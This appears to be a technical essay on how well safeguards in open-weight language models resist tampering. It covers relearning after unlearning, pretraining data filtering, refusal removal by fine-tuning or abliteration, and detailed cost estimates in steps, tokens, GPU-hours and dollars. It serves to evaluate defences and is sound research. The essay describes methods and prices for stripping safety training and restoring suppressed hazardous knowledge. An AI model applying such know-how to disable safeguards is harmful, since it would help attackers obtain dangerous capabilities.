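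The attacker doesn't need a specialist source of data. Anyone can write harmful requests, and the training examples only have to show the model complying with them. OpenAI didn't need written answers to remove gpt-oss's refusals, because it rewarded the model for any compliant answers it produced.

Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data barely changes this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.), which attacked a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 300 million tokens, also tested two smaller models from another team, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with toxic and harmful text removed. After both were fine-tuned on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. Stating a limit on the attacker's data is therefore useful mainly for safeguards that depend on the model lacking certain knowledge.

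### Suppressed knowledge comes back without the hazardous text

Unlearning can hide knowledge or remove it, and the attacker needs very different text in the two cases. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference exactly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

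$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is above zero, the weights still contain something about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Since the retraining facts do not reveal the test answers, any answers the model recovers must have been in the weights already.

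With Llama-3-8B, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy for all three unlearning methods. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and a version of the WMDP questions with the overlaps removed. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model after unlearning, although the percentage slightly overstates the recovery because a model that guesses also gets some answers right. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 53%, or about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

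An attacker can also recover suppressed knowledge without having any of the removed facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn text about Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it began to give her name again. For hazardous biology, they had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from public articles and checked that these did not directly answer any test question. Fine-tuning on this background brought back relevant answers to questions the model had stopped answering. In one published example, GPT-4 scored the answer's relevance at 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after the attack. A relevance score is weaker evidence than a check by an expert. In the tests on novels and fictional authors, the attack worked less well after longer unlearning.

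The recovery text may not have to be about the subject being recovered. Closely related text worked best in an earlier benchmark, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that the benchmark's more closely related datasets were also larger, so the models trained on them received more updates. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the novels.

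Yoon and colleagues found that sentence structure mattered more than subject matter. They made a model forget the names of some fictional authors, then trained it on either questions about other facts concerning those authors or questions that asked for different authors' names with the same phrasing. The similarly phrased questions brought back the forgotten names more reliably under all three unlearning methods. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover, so developers can partly correct this weakness.

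Assuming that the attacker has no hazardous text makes little difference for a safeguard that suppresses knowledge. A developer should test such a safeguard with harmless text, both related and unrelated to the hazardous topic, before spending money on a specialist dataset.

### *Deep Ignorance*: relearning a subject the model never saw

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of instructional and specialist material. To decide what to leave out of the training data, the team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

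The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage. In the second stage, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them, so the filter removed 5.0% of documents. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

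Many WMDP biology questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To measure the effect of filtering, the team therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version that hid the list of options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

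The attack used the same 24,453 documents from which the team had drawn the key terms. They hold about 153 million tokens, and the model was trained on them twice, or 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The repetition affects the earlier estimate of adapter size, because an adapter would need roughly 76 million parameters to memorise 153 million different tokens, half as many as for 300 million.

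The paper's recovery curves plot accuracy against the amount of fine-tuning, averaged over two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards of this kind. The difference was clearest when they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

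This is the best evidence so far that filtering can make relearning slow, but the measurement is coarse. Only about nine percentage points separate the filtered and unfiltered models on the harder-to-guess questions, and with 868 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The unfiltered model also scored fairly low. OLMo-2 7B, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 58.3% on the same questions. An attacker who wanted a capable assistant would need more than the unfiltered model's performance. The curves average four runs, so they don't show the best one, and the 2026 re-test by Rosati and colleagues is a further reason for caution.

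### How earlier attacks compare

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* lists the largest attacks in ten earlier papers that tried to bring out dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Eight of the ten used no more than 1,273 distinct examples. The table shows four of the ten and adds a calculated upper limit on the number of examples a run processed, counting repeats. It is an upper limit because each figure is a paper's maximum, and the maximums may come from different experiments.

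| Attack | Different examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Qi and colleagues, re-test of TAR | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The *Deep Ignorance* attack ran for 20 times as many steps as the original TAR tests and 10 times as many as the re-test, but used only about 1.5 times as many different examples as either. The small attacks at the top of the table were enough for their purpose because they only had to uncover knowledge that was still in the weights. An attack with 15 or 628 examples would not be a serious test of a filtered model.

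### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Filtering whole documents misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless pages, and a stricter filter removes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One version hides medical tokens from the model, while another keeps them as context but does not train the model to predict them.

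They then fine-tuned each model on openly available medical papers, using whichever learning rate was fastest, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to a model that had learned medicine normally. At the largest size, the attacker needed 13 times as much text when the tokens had been hidden as for the unlearned model, and three times as much when the tokens had been left readable. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reports.

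In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested selective gradient masking on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part, which was switched off while the model trained on some of the other articles. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes, because what the model learns about biology from unlabelled articles also tends to end up in the reserved part.

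The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. The masked model and a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science each needed 92 million.

| Experiment | Subject | Safeguard | Text needed, compared with a safeguard added after pretraining |
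|---|---|---|---:|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | Document filtering | Over 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| | | Hiding medical tokens | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Biology | Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 times |
| | | Selective gradient masking | 7 times |

The ratios all favour keeping knowledge out from the start, but they vary too much to give developers a rule of thumb. The experiments removed different subjects, used filters of different strictness and compared filtering with different safeguards. The two smaller studies also measured text prediction, which can recover before a model answers questions correctly. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn the removed knowledge, so a ratio measured on a small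 model may not hold for a large one.

The absolute amounts vary even more. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, or about 137 million, so an attacker who needed 92 million supplied two-thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model had seen. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, a filtered model four times the size caught up with the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens. The choice of test text may explain part of the difference. Shilov and colleagues tested the model on the same kind of article they had removed. Glarou and Jaggi tested theirs on research papers, and if the unfiltered model had seen few of those, it would have been easy to match.

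### Whether an attacker could assemble the text

O'Brien and colleagues accept that resisting 10,000 training steps is not much protection in itself. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that good training text may be the real bottleneck, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Only part of that sum went to biology text, since it also paid for the questions and for material on chemistry and cybersecurity. They estimate that a comparable collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help.

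If that is right, the attack is too expensive for the lone attacker at RAND's second tier, who has $10,000 in total. But the estimate assumes that the attacker needs text as good as WMDP's. Someone who gathered published papers without expert help would spend much less and probably get worse text. *Deep Ignorance* leaves open how much worse text would weaken the attack.

Researchers have to apply for access to the study's corpus, and the team did not release the documents its filter removed. These controls stop an attacker from simply downloading the same collection. They do less to prevent someone from assembling a similar one, because the corpus includes ordinary biology papers and a filter removes text only from one developer's training set. O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to collect than their fairly harmless substitute. This is plausible, but their experiment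 could not test it.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives some support to the bottleneck argument. Wallace and colleagues' remark about needing more than a novice's expertise refers to a group of internal datasets. One of these, which OpenAI created with the specialist firm Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written procedures tend to leave out. An attacker can find papers more easily than this kind of material. However, the remark is a judgement made in passing, and the team did not ask a novice to try.

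Attackers could also have another AI model write the text. The background paragraphs in the experiment by Hu and colleagues show that this already works for suppressed knowledge, but the evidence for missing knowledge is thin. OpenAI's o3 produced useful exercises in finding laboratory errors, but it did so by altering real protocols, and gpt-oss had not lost its knowledge of the subject. A model able and willing to write a full and accurate course on a dangerous subject could also help the attacker directly. Tampering would then be worthwhile only if the attacker could not count on keeping access to that model, for example because it was closed and its provider might cut them off.

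In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with deliberate errors, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to teach the truth. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology tests. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, testers cannot assume that a model has learned correct biology when its score rises after an attack with model-written text.

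### Supplying the information in the prompt

An attacker who has the right document may be able to put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* asked models 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, models trained on filtered data answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two safeguards gave some protection against both fine-tuning and supplying the abstract, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

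So a claim that filtering withstands 300 million tokens of training does not cover an attacker who does no training and pastes a page of text into the prompt. However, the test was easy, because the team designed the questions so that a person with no expertise could answer them from the abstract. Someone who had the abstract would gain little from asking a model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a human can usually find it with the same tool.

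The harder case is a project that draws on many documents, where somebody has to choose the relevant ones, notice contradictions and work out why a procedure failed. Casper and colleagues call for comparing models with and without knowledge of a subject on complex, realistic tasks, when both can look things up. If the two performed equally well, filtering would offer little protection against anyone with access to the literature. If the model with the knowledge did much better, an attacker would still have a reason to make a filtered model relearn the subject.

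### Measuring the data bottleneck

Casper and colleagues call it unclear how far the need for data holds attackers back, and they ask how much text a model needs to learn a dangerous capability, how good the text must be, and how the answers change with model size. A direct experiment would keep the filtered model, the training budget and the number of attempts the same and change only the text. With medicine or another harmless subject as the stand-in, the tester could compare:

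- A collection chosen by experts, in full and cut to a half, a tenth and a hundredth.
- Whatever a person with no training in the subject can gather in a fixed number of hours, with and without an AI agent's help.
- Text written by an open-weight model that knows the subject.
- Harmless text from neighbouring subjects.
- No training at all, with the relevant documents supplied in the prompt.

The tester would record the hours and money spent on each collection, and judge the results with questions that no collection answers word for word. A model with suppressed knowledge should go through the same tests, to show how much of any recovery comes from the weights rather than the collected text.

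Comparing results from the first two collections would most directly measure how much an attacker is limited by a lack of expertise in choosing data. Suppose the experts' text raises a filtered model's test score from 34% to 60%. If the novice's text raises it to 58%, expertise is not much of an obstacle, and the developer should assume that any attacker who can run the training can also find the text. If the novice's text raises it only to 40%, the developer has reason to treat data as a limit, at least until somebody publishes a better collection.

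No study has run this comparison, so a developer should not count on attackers lacking data. It is safer to give the simulated attacker good text and state exactly what that text was. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, that means training twice on 153 million tokens of text about dual-use biology, from 24,453 documents that specialists collected for research. The tester supplies no documents in the prompt when scoring the model.

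## Converting between steps, tokens, computation, time and money

"Two passes through 153 million tokens" specifies how much text the attacker trains on. A reader who wants to know whether a hobbyist could afford the attack needs a price, and one comparing it with the TAR experiments needs a number of steps. Casper and colleagues write that existing testing toolkits have not solved the problem of varied measures (tokens, steps, compute, effort). Simple arithmetic converts most of these measures into one another if the developer publishes a few facts about the run.

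### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates of the weights | The amount of text in each update | Someone repeating an experiment with the same settings |
| Tokens | Text processed, including repeats | The size of the model and how much of the text is distinct | Someone collecting the text |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Memory and the speed of the hardware | Someone comparing attacks on models of different sizes |
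| GPU-hours | Hours of work, added up over all GPUs | The type of GPU and how efficiently the software uses it | Someone planning the run |
| Dollars | The rental bill | The date and terms of the price, and any unpaid work | Someone deciding which attackers can afford it |

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Papers often use "FLOPS" for both the total number of operations and the number per second, as *Deep Ignorance* does. GPU-hours also differ from elapsed time, since eight GPUs working for one hour use eight GPU-hours.

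The choice of unit can make a result look better than it is. A team that tests its defence with very small batches can report thousands of steps for an attack that processes little text, while a team that wants its attack to look easy can report only a few steps by using large batches.

### The conversions

A batch consists of several passages of text, called sequences. Four formulas lead from steps to dollars:

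$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{sequences per step} \times \text{tokens per sequence}$$

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{FLOPs per second on one GPU} \times 3{,}600}$$

$$\text{dollars} = \text{GPU-hours} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The second formula has a factor of 6 because full fine-tuning needs three multiplications and three additions per weight for each token.

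In the running example, 10,000 steps cover 300 million tokens, or 30,000 tokens a step. This roughly matches the settings in *Deep Ignorance*, where each step had 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, for a maximum of 32,768. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the computation is

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

If an Nvidia H100 achieves $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, the attack takes 8.6 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $26.

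Without memory-saving techniques, full fine-tuning of this model would not fit on one H100. Two H100s would finish in a little over four hours for the same price, if the software split the work between them perfectly.

### Choosing a realistic speed

Nvidia gives the H100 a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second for the number format commonly used in training. Real training runs are slower. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second on each GPU during pretraining, 56% of the peak.

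Some of that work was repetition. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results and calculated them again when it needed them, a technique called activation checkpointing. Mainly for this reason, the team measured 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. Counting only the 6 that the standard formula includes, the speed was

$$5.58 \times 10^{14} \times \frac{6}{8.32} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{14}.$$

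A well-run pretraining job therefore achieved the assumed speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$. Each factor has to be used with its matching speed. Both 6 with $4.0 \times 10^{14}$ and 8.32 with $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ give 8.6 hours for the running example, but 8.32 with $4.0 \times 10^{14}$ gives 12 hours because it counts the repeated work twice.

### What an hour cost in late 2026

Three dollars an hour was a reasonable price for an H100 in October 2026, but prices varied. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals on 16 October and a provisional median of $3.53 for 36 advertised prices that week. The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The attack costs about $24, $30 and $39 at these prices, respectively.

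S&P Global Energy, which publishes daily price assessments for GPU rental, says prices vary with the GPU generation, provider, type of service and contract. It prices interruptible rentals, which the provider can cut short, separately from on-demand ones. An attacker can use an interruptible machine by saving the weights regularly and resuming after each interruption.

A price also needs a date, because rental prices can change quickly. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in late May 2026 that the price of renting an H100 had risen 63% in a month.

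### Why other estimates differ from $26

An informal forum estimate from 2026 puts the *Deep Ignorance* attack at about $200, nearly eight times the figure above. The hardware described in the paper accounts for most of the difference. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or about 34 GPU-hours. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, and it costs more to rent. 정 (2026), in the Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives a price of $4.56 an hour on 7 September, from the trading platform Ornn. Nebius charged $5.40 from October.

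| Basis | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formula, H100, assumed price | 8.6 | $3.00 | $26 |
| Formula, H100, Nebius price | 8.6 | $4.50 | $39 |
| Reported time, H200, Ornn price | 34 | $4.56 | $155 |
| Reported time, H200, Nebius price | 34 | $5.40 | $184 |

The cost in the last row is about seven times that in the first, because the run took four times as many GPU-hours and each hour cost 1.8 times as much. The reported time implies a speed of only about $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, roughly a tenth of the peak. The paper doesn't explain the low speed. Small batches probably left the GPUs partly idle, and any pauses to test the model would have added time.

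It is also unclear whether the 17 hours is for each attack or for all four runs against a model. If it covers all four, each run took about 8.5 GPU-hours, almost exactly the formula's estimate, and the whole set would cost $184. Reading it as the time for each attack seems more natural, since short fine-tuning runs rarely use their hardware as efficiently as large pretraining jobs. Until somebody reports the time for a single run, $25 to $185 is a fair range for the rental cost of one attack.

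Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars agrees with the lower part of this range on cost but not on time. Finishing the running example in half an hour would take about 17 H100s working in perfect parallel. With shorter sequences, one H100 could finish thousands of steps in minutes. On the same model, 3,000 steps of 16 sequences with 200 tokens each would take it about 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar. Thousands of steps can therefore cost anywhere from under a dollar to tens of dollars, even for one model.

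### Two defences that change places

Two hypothetical defences show how much the choice of unit matters. Defence A protects a model with 8 billion parameters, and Defence B protects one with 1 billion. Each row of the table describes the largest attack that the defence withstood, with the cost calculated from the same speed and hourly rate as in the running example.

| | Defence A | Defence B | Larger figure |
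|---|---:|---:|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 500 | A, by 4 times |
| Sequences per step | 8 | 64 | |
| Tokens per sequence | 500 | 500 | |
| Total tokens | 8 million | 16 million | B, by 2 times |
| FLOPs | $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{16}$ | A, by 4 times |
| Rental cost | $0.80 | $0.20 | A, by 4 times |

Defence A looks stronger in steps, weaker in tokens and stronger in dollars. The dollar figures measure what the attacker has to pay, but they don't show that A is the better technique, because its cost advantage comes entirely from protecting a larger model. A fair comparison would apply both techniques to the same model and attack them with the same text.

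The same reversal occurs among published experiments. *Deep Ignorance* lists an earlier attack by Łucki and colleagues that used up to 3,000 steps with one example per step. The largest TAR attack used 500 steps with 128 examples per step. At its maximum length, the first attack had six times as many steps, but the second processed about 21 times as many examples (64,000 against 3,000). These are the sizes of the attacks each team ran, so they don't show which safeguard was harder to break.

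The formulas convert one attack's description into other units, but they can't predict how a different attack would turn out. An attack with 500 steps of 64 sequences processes as much text as one with 32,000 steps of a single sequence, but the first makes 500 large, steady updates and the second makes 32,000 small, erratic ones. A defence could withstand one of these attacks and fail against the other. A developer who reports only the total tokens leaves out information that an independent tester needs to repeat the attack.

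### Where the formula goes wrong

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, because they send it through a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token. The formula puts the cost of training it on 300 million tokens at about $440 if it counts every parameter, but $19 if it counts only the active ones. The $19 estimate counts the arithmetic correctly, but it assumes that the hardware runs at full efficiency, which is harder to achieve when tokens keep going to different experts. The attacker also has to store all 117 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 1,900 GB, or 24 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

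For LoRA, the factor of 6 falls to about 4, because training doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights. The running example would then cost about $17. An attacker who owned a suitable consumer card would pay no rent. At $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per second, the attack would take about two days and use a few dollars' worth of electricity.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in its sequence, which grows with sequence length. For the architecture in *Deep Ignorance*, this adds at most 8% at 2,048 tokens per sequence, but it could more than double the total at 32,768 tokens.

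Reinforcement learning requires the model to write text before it can learn from it. If an attacker uses 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and the average attempt is 1,000 tokens long, the 6.9-billion-parameter model has to generate 320 million tokens. Generating a token takes only 2 FLOPs per parameter, but the model produces each attempt one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. If the GPU performed a tenth as many FLOPs per second during generation as during training, generation would take 31 GPU-hours, compared with 9 for the training itself. The total cost would be about $120, plus the cost of scoring the attempts. A formula that covered only training would miss about three-quarters of the $120.

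At the other extreme, some attacks are so short that the training costs almost nothing. The longest harmful fine-tuning run in the Safety Gap experiments used roughly 77,000 tokens. By the formula, that run would take nine seconds on an H100 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and cost less than a cent. Downloading the model and loading it into memory would take much longer than training it. Abliteration costs nothing by the formula, although the attacker still has to run the model to decide what to edit.

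### Failed attempts, data and staff time

The $26 covers one run, but an attacker may need many. The staged search described earlier, with 46 runs and 1.2 billion tokens, would cost about $104 by the formula. It would cost about $730 at the slower speed implied by the reported times and the Nebius price for H200s. Forty full runs would cost between $1,000 and $7,300. Even $7,300 is within the $10,000 total budget of RAND's second tier, though it excludes the cost of testing each model.

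The attacker's time can easily cost more than the computation. RAND's fourth tier works out to $100,000 per person per year, or about $50 an hour. At that rate, two weeks of full-time work costs $4,000, about 150 times the price of a single run. A criminal who hires somebody has to pay this, though a hobbyist who enjoys the work may count their own time as free. The training text may cost even more, since *Deep Ignorance* estimates that a collection like its own would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

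Compute is therefore the easiest cost of the attack to estimate, and possibly the smallest. A developer who reports only the rental cost understates what the attack would cost someone who had to pay for everything, but adding a professional's salary would overstate the cost to a hobbyist. It is more useful to report the rental cost and the hours of skilled work separately, so that readers can apply the wage that fits their attacker.

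### Published price tags

The best-known price for tampering comes from *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), which reported removing the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. The same year, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to do this for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions with one GPU and less than $200. Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) instead reported times on a single GPU, which were one minute for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version.

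| Year | Attack | Model size | Hardware | Published figure |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 2023 | *BadLlama*, refusal removal | 13 billion | Rented computing | Under $200 |
| 2023 | Lermen and colleagues, refusal removal | 7 to 70 billion | One GPU | Under $200 |
| 2024 | *Badllama 3*, refusal removal | 8 billion | One GPU | 1 minute |
| 2024 | *Badllama 3*, refusal removal | 70 billion | One GPU | 30 minutes |
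| 2025 | *Deep Ignorance*, relearning | 6.9 billion | Two H200s | About 17 hours |
| 2026 | Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps | Not specified | Not specified | Tens of dollars |

At $3 an hour, half an hour on one GPU costs $1.50. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the earlier $200 figure is a ceiling on a budget, while the $1.50 covers only the GPU time for one successful run, without the experiments that led to it. The drop from $200 to $1.50 therefore doesn't show a hundredfold improvement in a year.

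The $200 from 2023 is also unrelated to the forum's $200 for *Deep Ignorance*. The 2023 figure covers removing refusals from models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the forum's covers an attempt to restore missing knowledge to a model a tenth of that size. Filtering largely withstood that attempt.

Dollar figures for removing a model's refusals are now mostly uninformative because a free tool does it in minutes. The seven-figure computing budget in OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss was a limit on the simulated attacker, and Wallace and colleagues did not publish the attack's actual cost.

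## Comparing the cost of tampering with the cost of an unsafeguarded model

An attacker wants a capable model that will help with their purpose, and tampering is only one way to get it. If a similar model without safeguards costs less, they have no reason to tamper. The cost of attacking the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whether $26 or $184, is therefore not enough to determine how much its safeguard protects people.

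### The cheaper of two prices

Let $C$ be the circumvention cost, which is the total cost of making a safeguarded model useful for the attacker's purpose, including text, failed runs and skilled work. Let $S$ be the price of the cheapest substitute of similar ability. The attacker has to pay

$$B = \min(C, S).$$

A safeguard can raise $C$ but has no effect on $S$, so it adds protection only until $C$ reaches $S$.

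Suppose an attacker can tamper with an unprotected model for $10 or buy a good enough substitute for $5,000. A safeguard that raises the cost of tampering to $2,000 adds $1,990 to what the attacker must spend. A safeguard that raises it to $100,000 adds only $4,990, because the attacker would buy the substitute instead. The second safeguard is 50 times as expensive to break but adds only about 2.5 times as much to the attacker's cost.

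"Similar ability" means similar ability for the attacker's purpose. Many models can write abusive messages, but perhaps only the best open-weight model can help with the hardest part of a technical project. The same safeguard can therefore be valuable on a leading model but worthless on one that is less capable than other available models.

The rule also assumes that attackers compare the two costs. A novice may try one famous model, fail and give up, so a safeguard can stop some people who could have succeeded with another model.

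### Training the model from scratch

The most expensive substitute is usually a new model that the attacker trains without the safeguard. Its cost is a ceiling on the protection that any safeguard can add. For the running example, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of pretraining text, the computation is

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

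That takes about 15,800 H100-hours and costs $47,000 at the speed and price used for the $26 estimate. *Deep Ignorance* reports almost the same time, 15,632 hours, or about five days on 128 GPUs.

The 300-million-token attack uses about 0.05% as much compute as pretraining the model. A safeguard on this model would have to withstand about 1,800 times as much fine-tuning before tampering took as much compute as pretraining a model from scratch. The TAR threat model of Tamirisa and colleagues limits the attacker's compute but doesn't give the limit as a percentage. Even 1% of the pretraining compute would be enough to fine-tune on 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as the attack used.

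An attacker would probably need to spend less than $47,000 on a filtered model, because they don't have to repeat all of its training. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the source of the $200 estimate for this attack, points out that most pretraining text is irrelevant to any particular misuse. If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the filtered model on that much similar text would cost about $4,000 in computing and might restore most of what the unfiltered model learned from those documents. The experiment did not test this, and the attacker would still have to collect the text.

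For a newcomer, however, $47,000 is too low, because it pays for one successful run by an experienced team. The $476,000 computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* covered all its pretraining runs, which produced several models, but a newcomer would also have to pay for experiments and mistakes.

The ceiling is far higher for a large model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that training gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer.

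| Model | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | 300 million tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example, 6.9 billion parameters | 15,800 | $47,000 | $26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Just over 210,000 | Just over $630,000 | $14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $6.3 million | $19 |

The last column counts only active parameters, so it is a minimum for the two gpt-oss models. Even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b would cost less than a thousandth as much as training it.

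Someone estimating the ceiling for another mixture-of-experts model should use reported GPU hours, where they exist, instead of the conversion formula. The formula implies that a model with 5.1 billion active parameters would have to train on almost 100 trillion tokens to use the reported 2.1 million hours. OpenAI says only that it used trillions of tokens, so the GPUs probably ran much less efficiently than the formula assumes, or the reported hours include other work.

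Training a model of this size takes more than money. Wallace and colleagues assumed that even their simulated expert team could not build a model as good as gpt-oss, although a $6.3 million training run could fit within the team's seven-figure computing budget. An attacker at the top of that range could rent the hardware for one run but would still need trillions of tokens of good text, a working training system and people who had done it before. A budget limit in dollars alone therefore understates how hard it is to replace the largest models.

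### Cheaper substitutes

Few attackers would train a model from scratch, because the other substitutes cost so much less.

**A base model.** Developers often publish both a base version of a model, which has only been through pretraining, and a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base version has nearly the same knowledge. On the harder-to-guess WMDP biology questions, *Deep Ignorance* reports scores of 58.3% for the base version of OLMo-2 7B and 56.5% for the instruction-trained version. For Gemma-3 4B, the scores are 52.4% and 53.7%.

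Base models are poor at following instructions, but an attacker can fix that by training them on harmless examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost about 50 cents. A developer who spends heavily on durable refusals and then publishes the base version therefore gains very little. Pretraining data filtering doesn't have this weakness, because neither version was trained on the removed text.

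An attacker can download another developer's open model and remove its refusals, which costs less than a dollar in computing for small models. How well this substitute works depends on the knowledge that model contains. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on the same biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%. Gemma-3 4B also outscored the unfiltered model, with little more than half as many parameters.

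Nobody looking for hazardous biological knowledge would therefore have a reason to attack the filtered model, especially since the researchers also published the unfiltered version. The researchers designed the experiment to measure a technique, so this is not a criticism of it. But the same result in a commercial model would protect people only if attackers had a reason to prefer that model to competing ones.

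A fair comparison subjects the rival model to the same tampering as the target and gives it the same tools. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the open rivals of gpt-oss, but they included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. This gave them some idea of what a rival could do with better tools.

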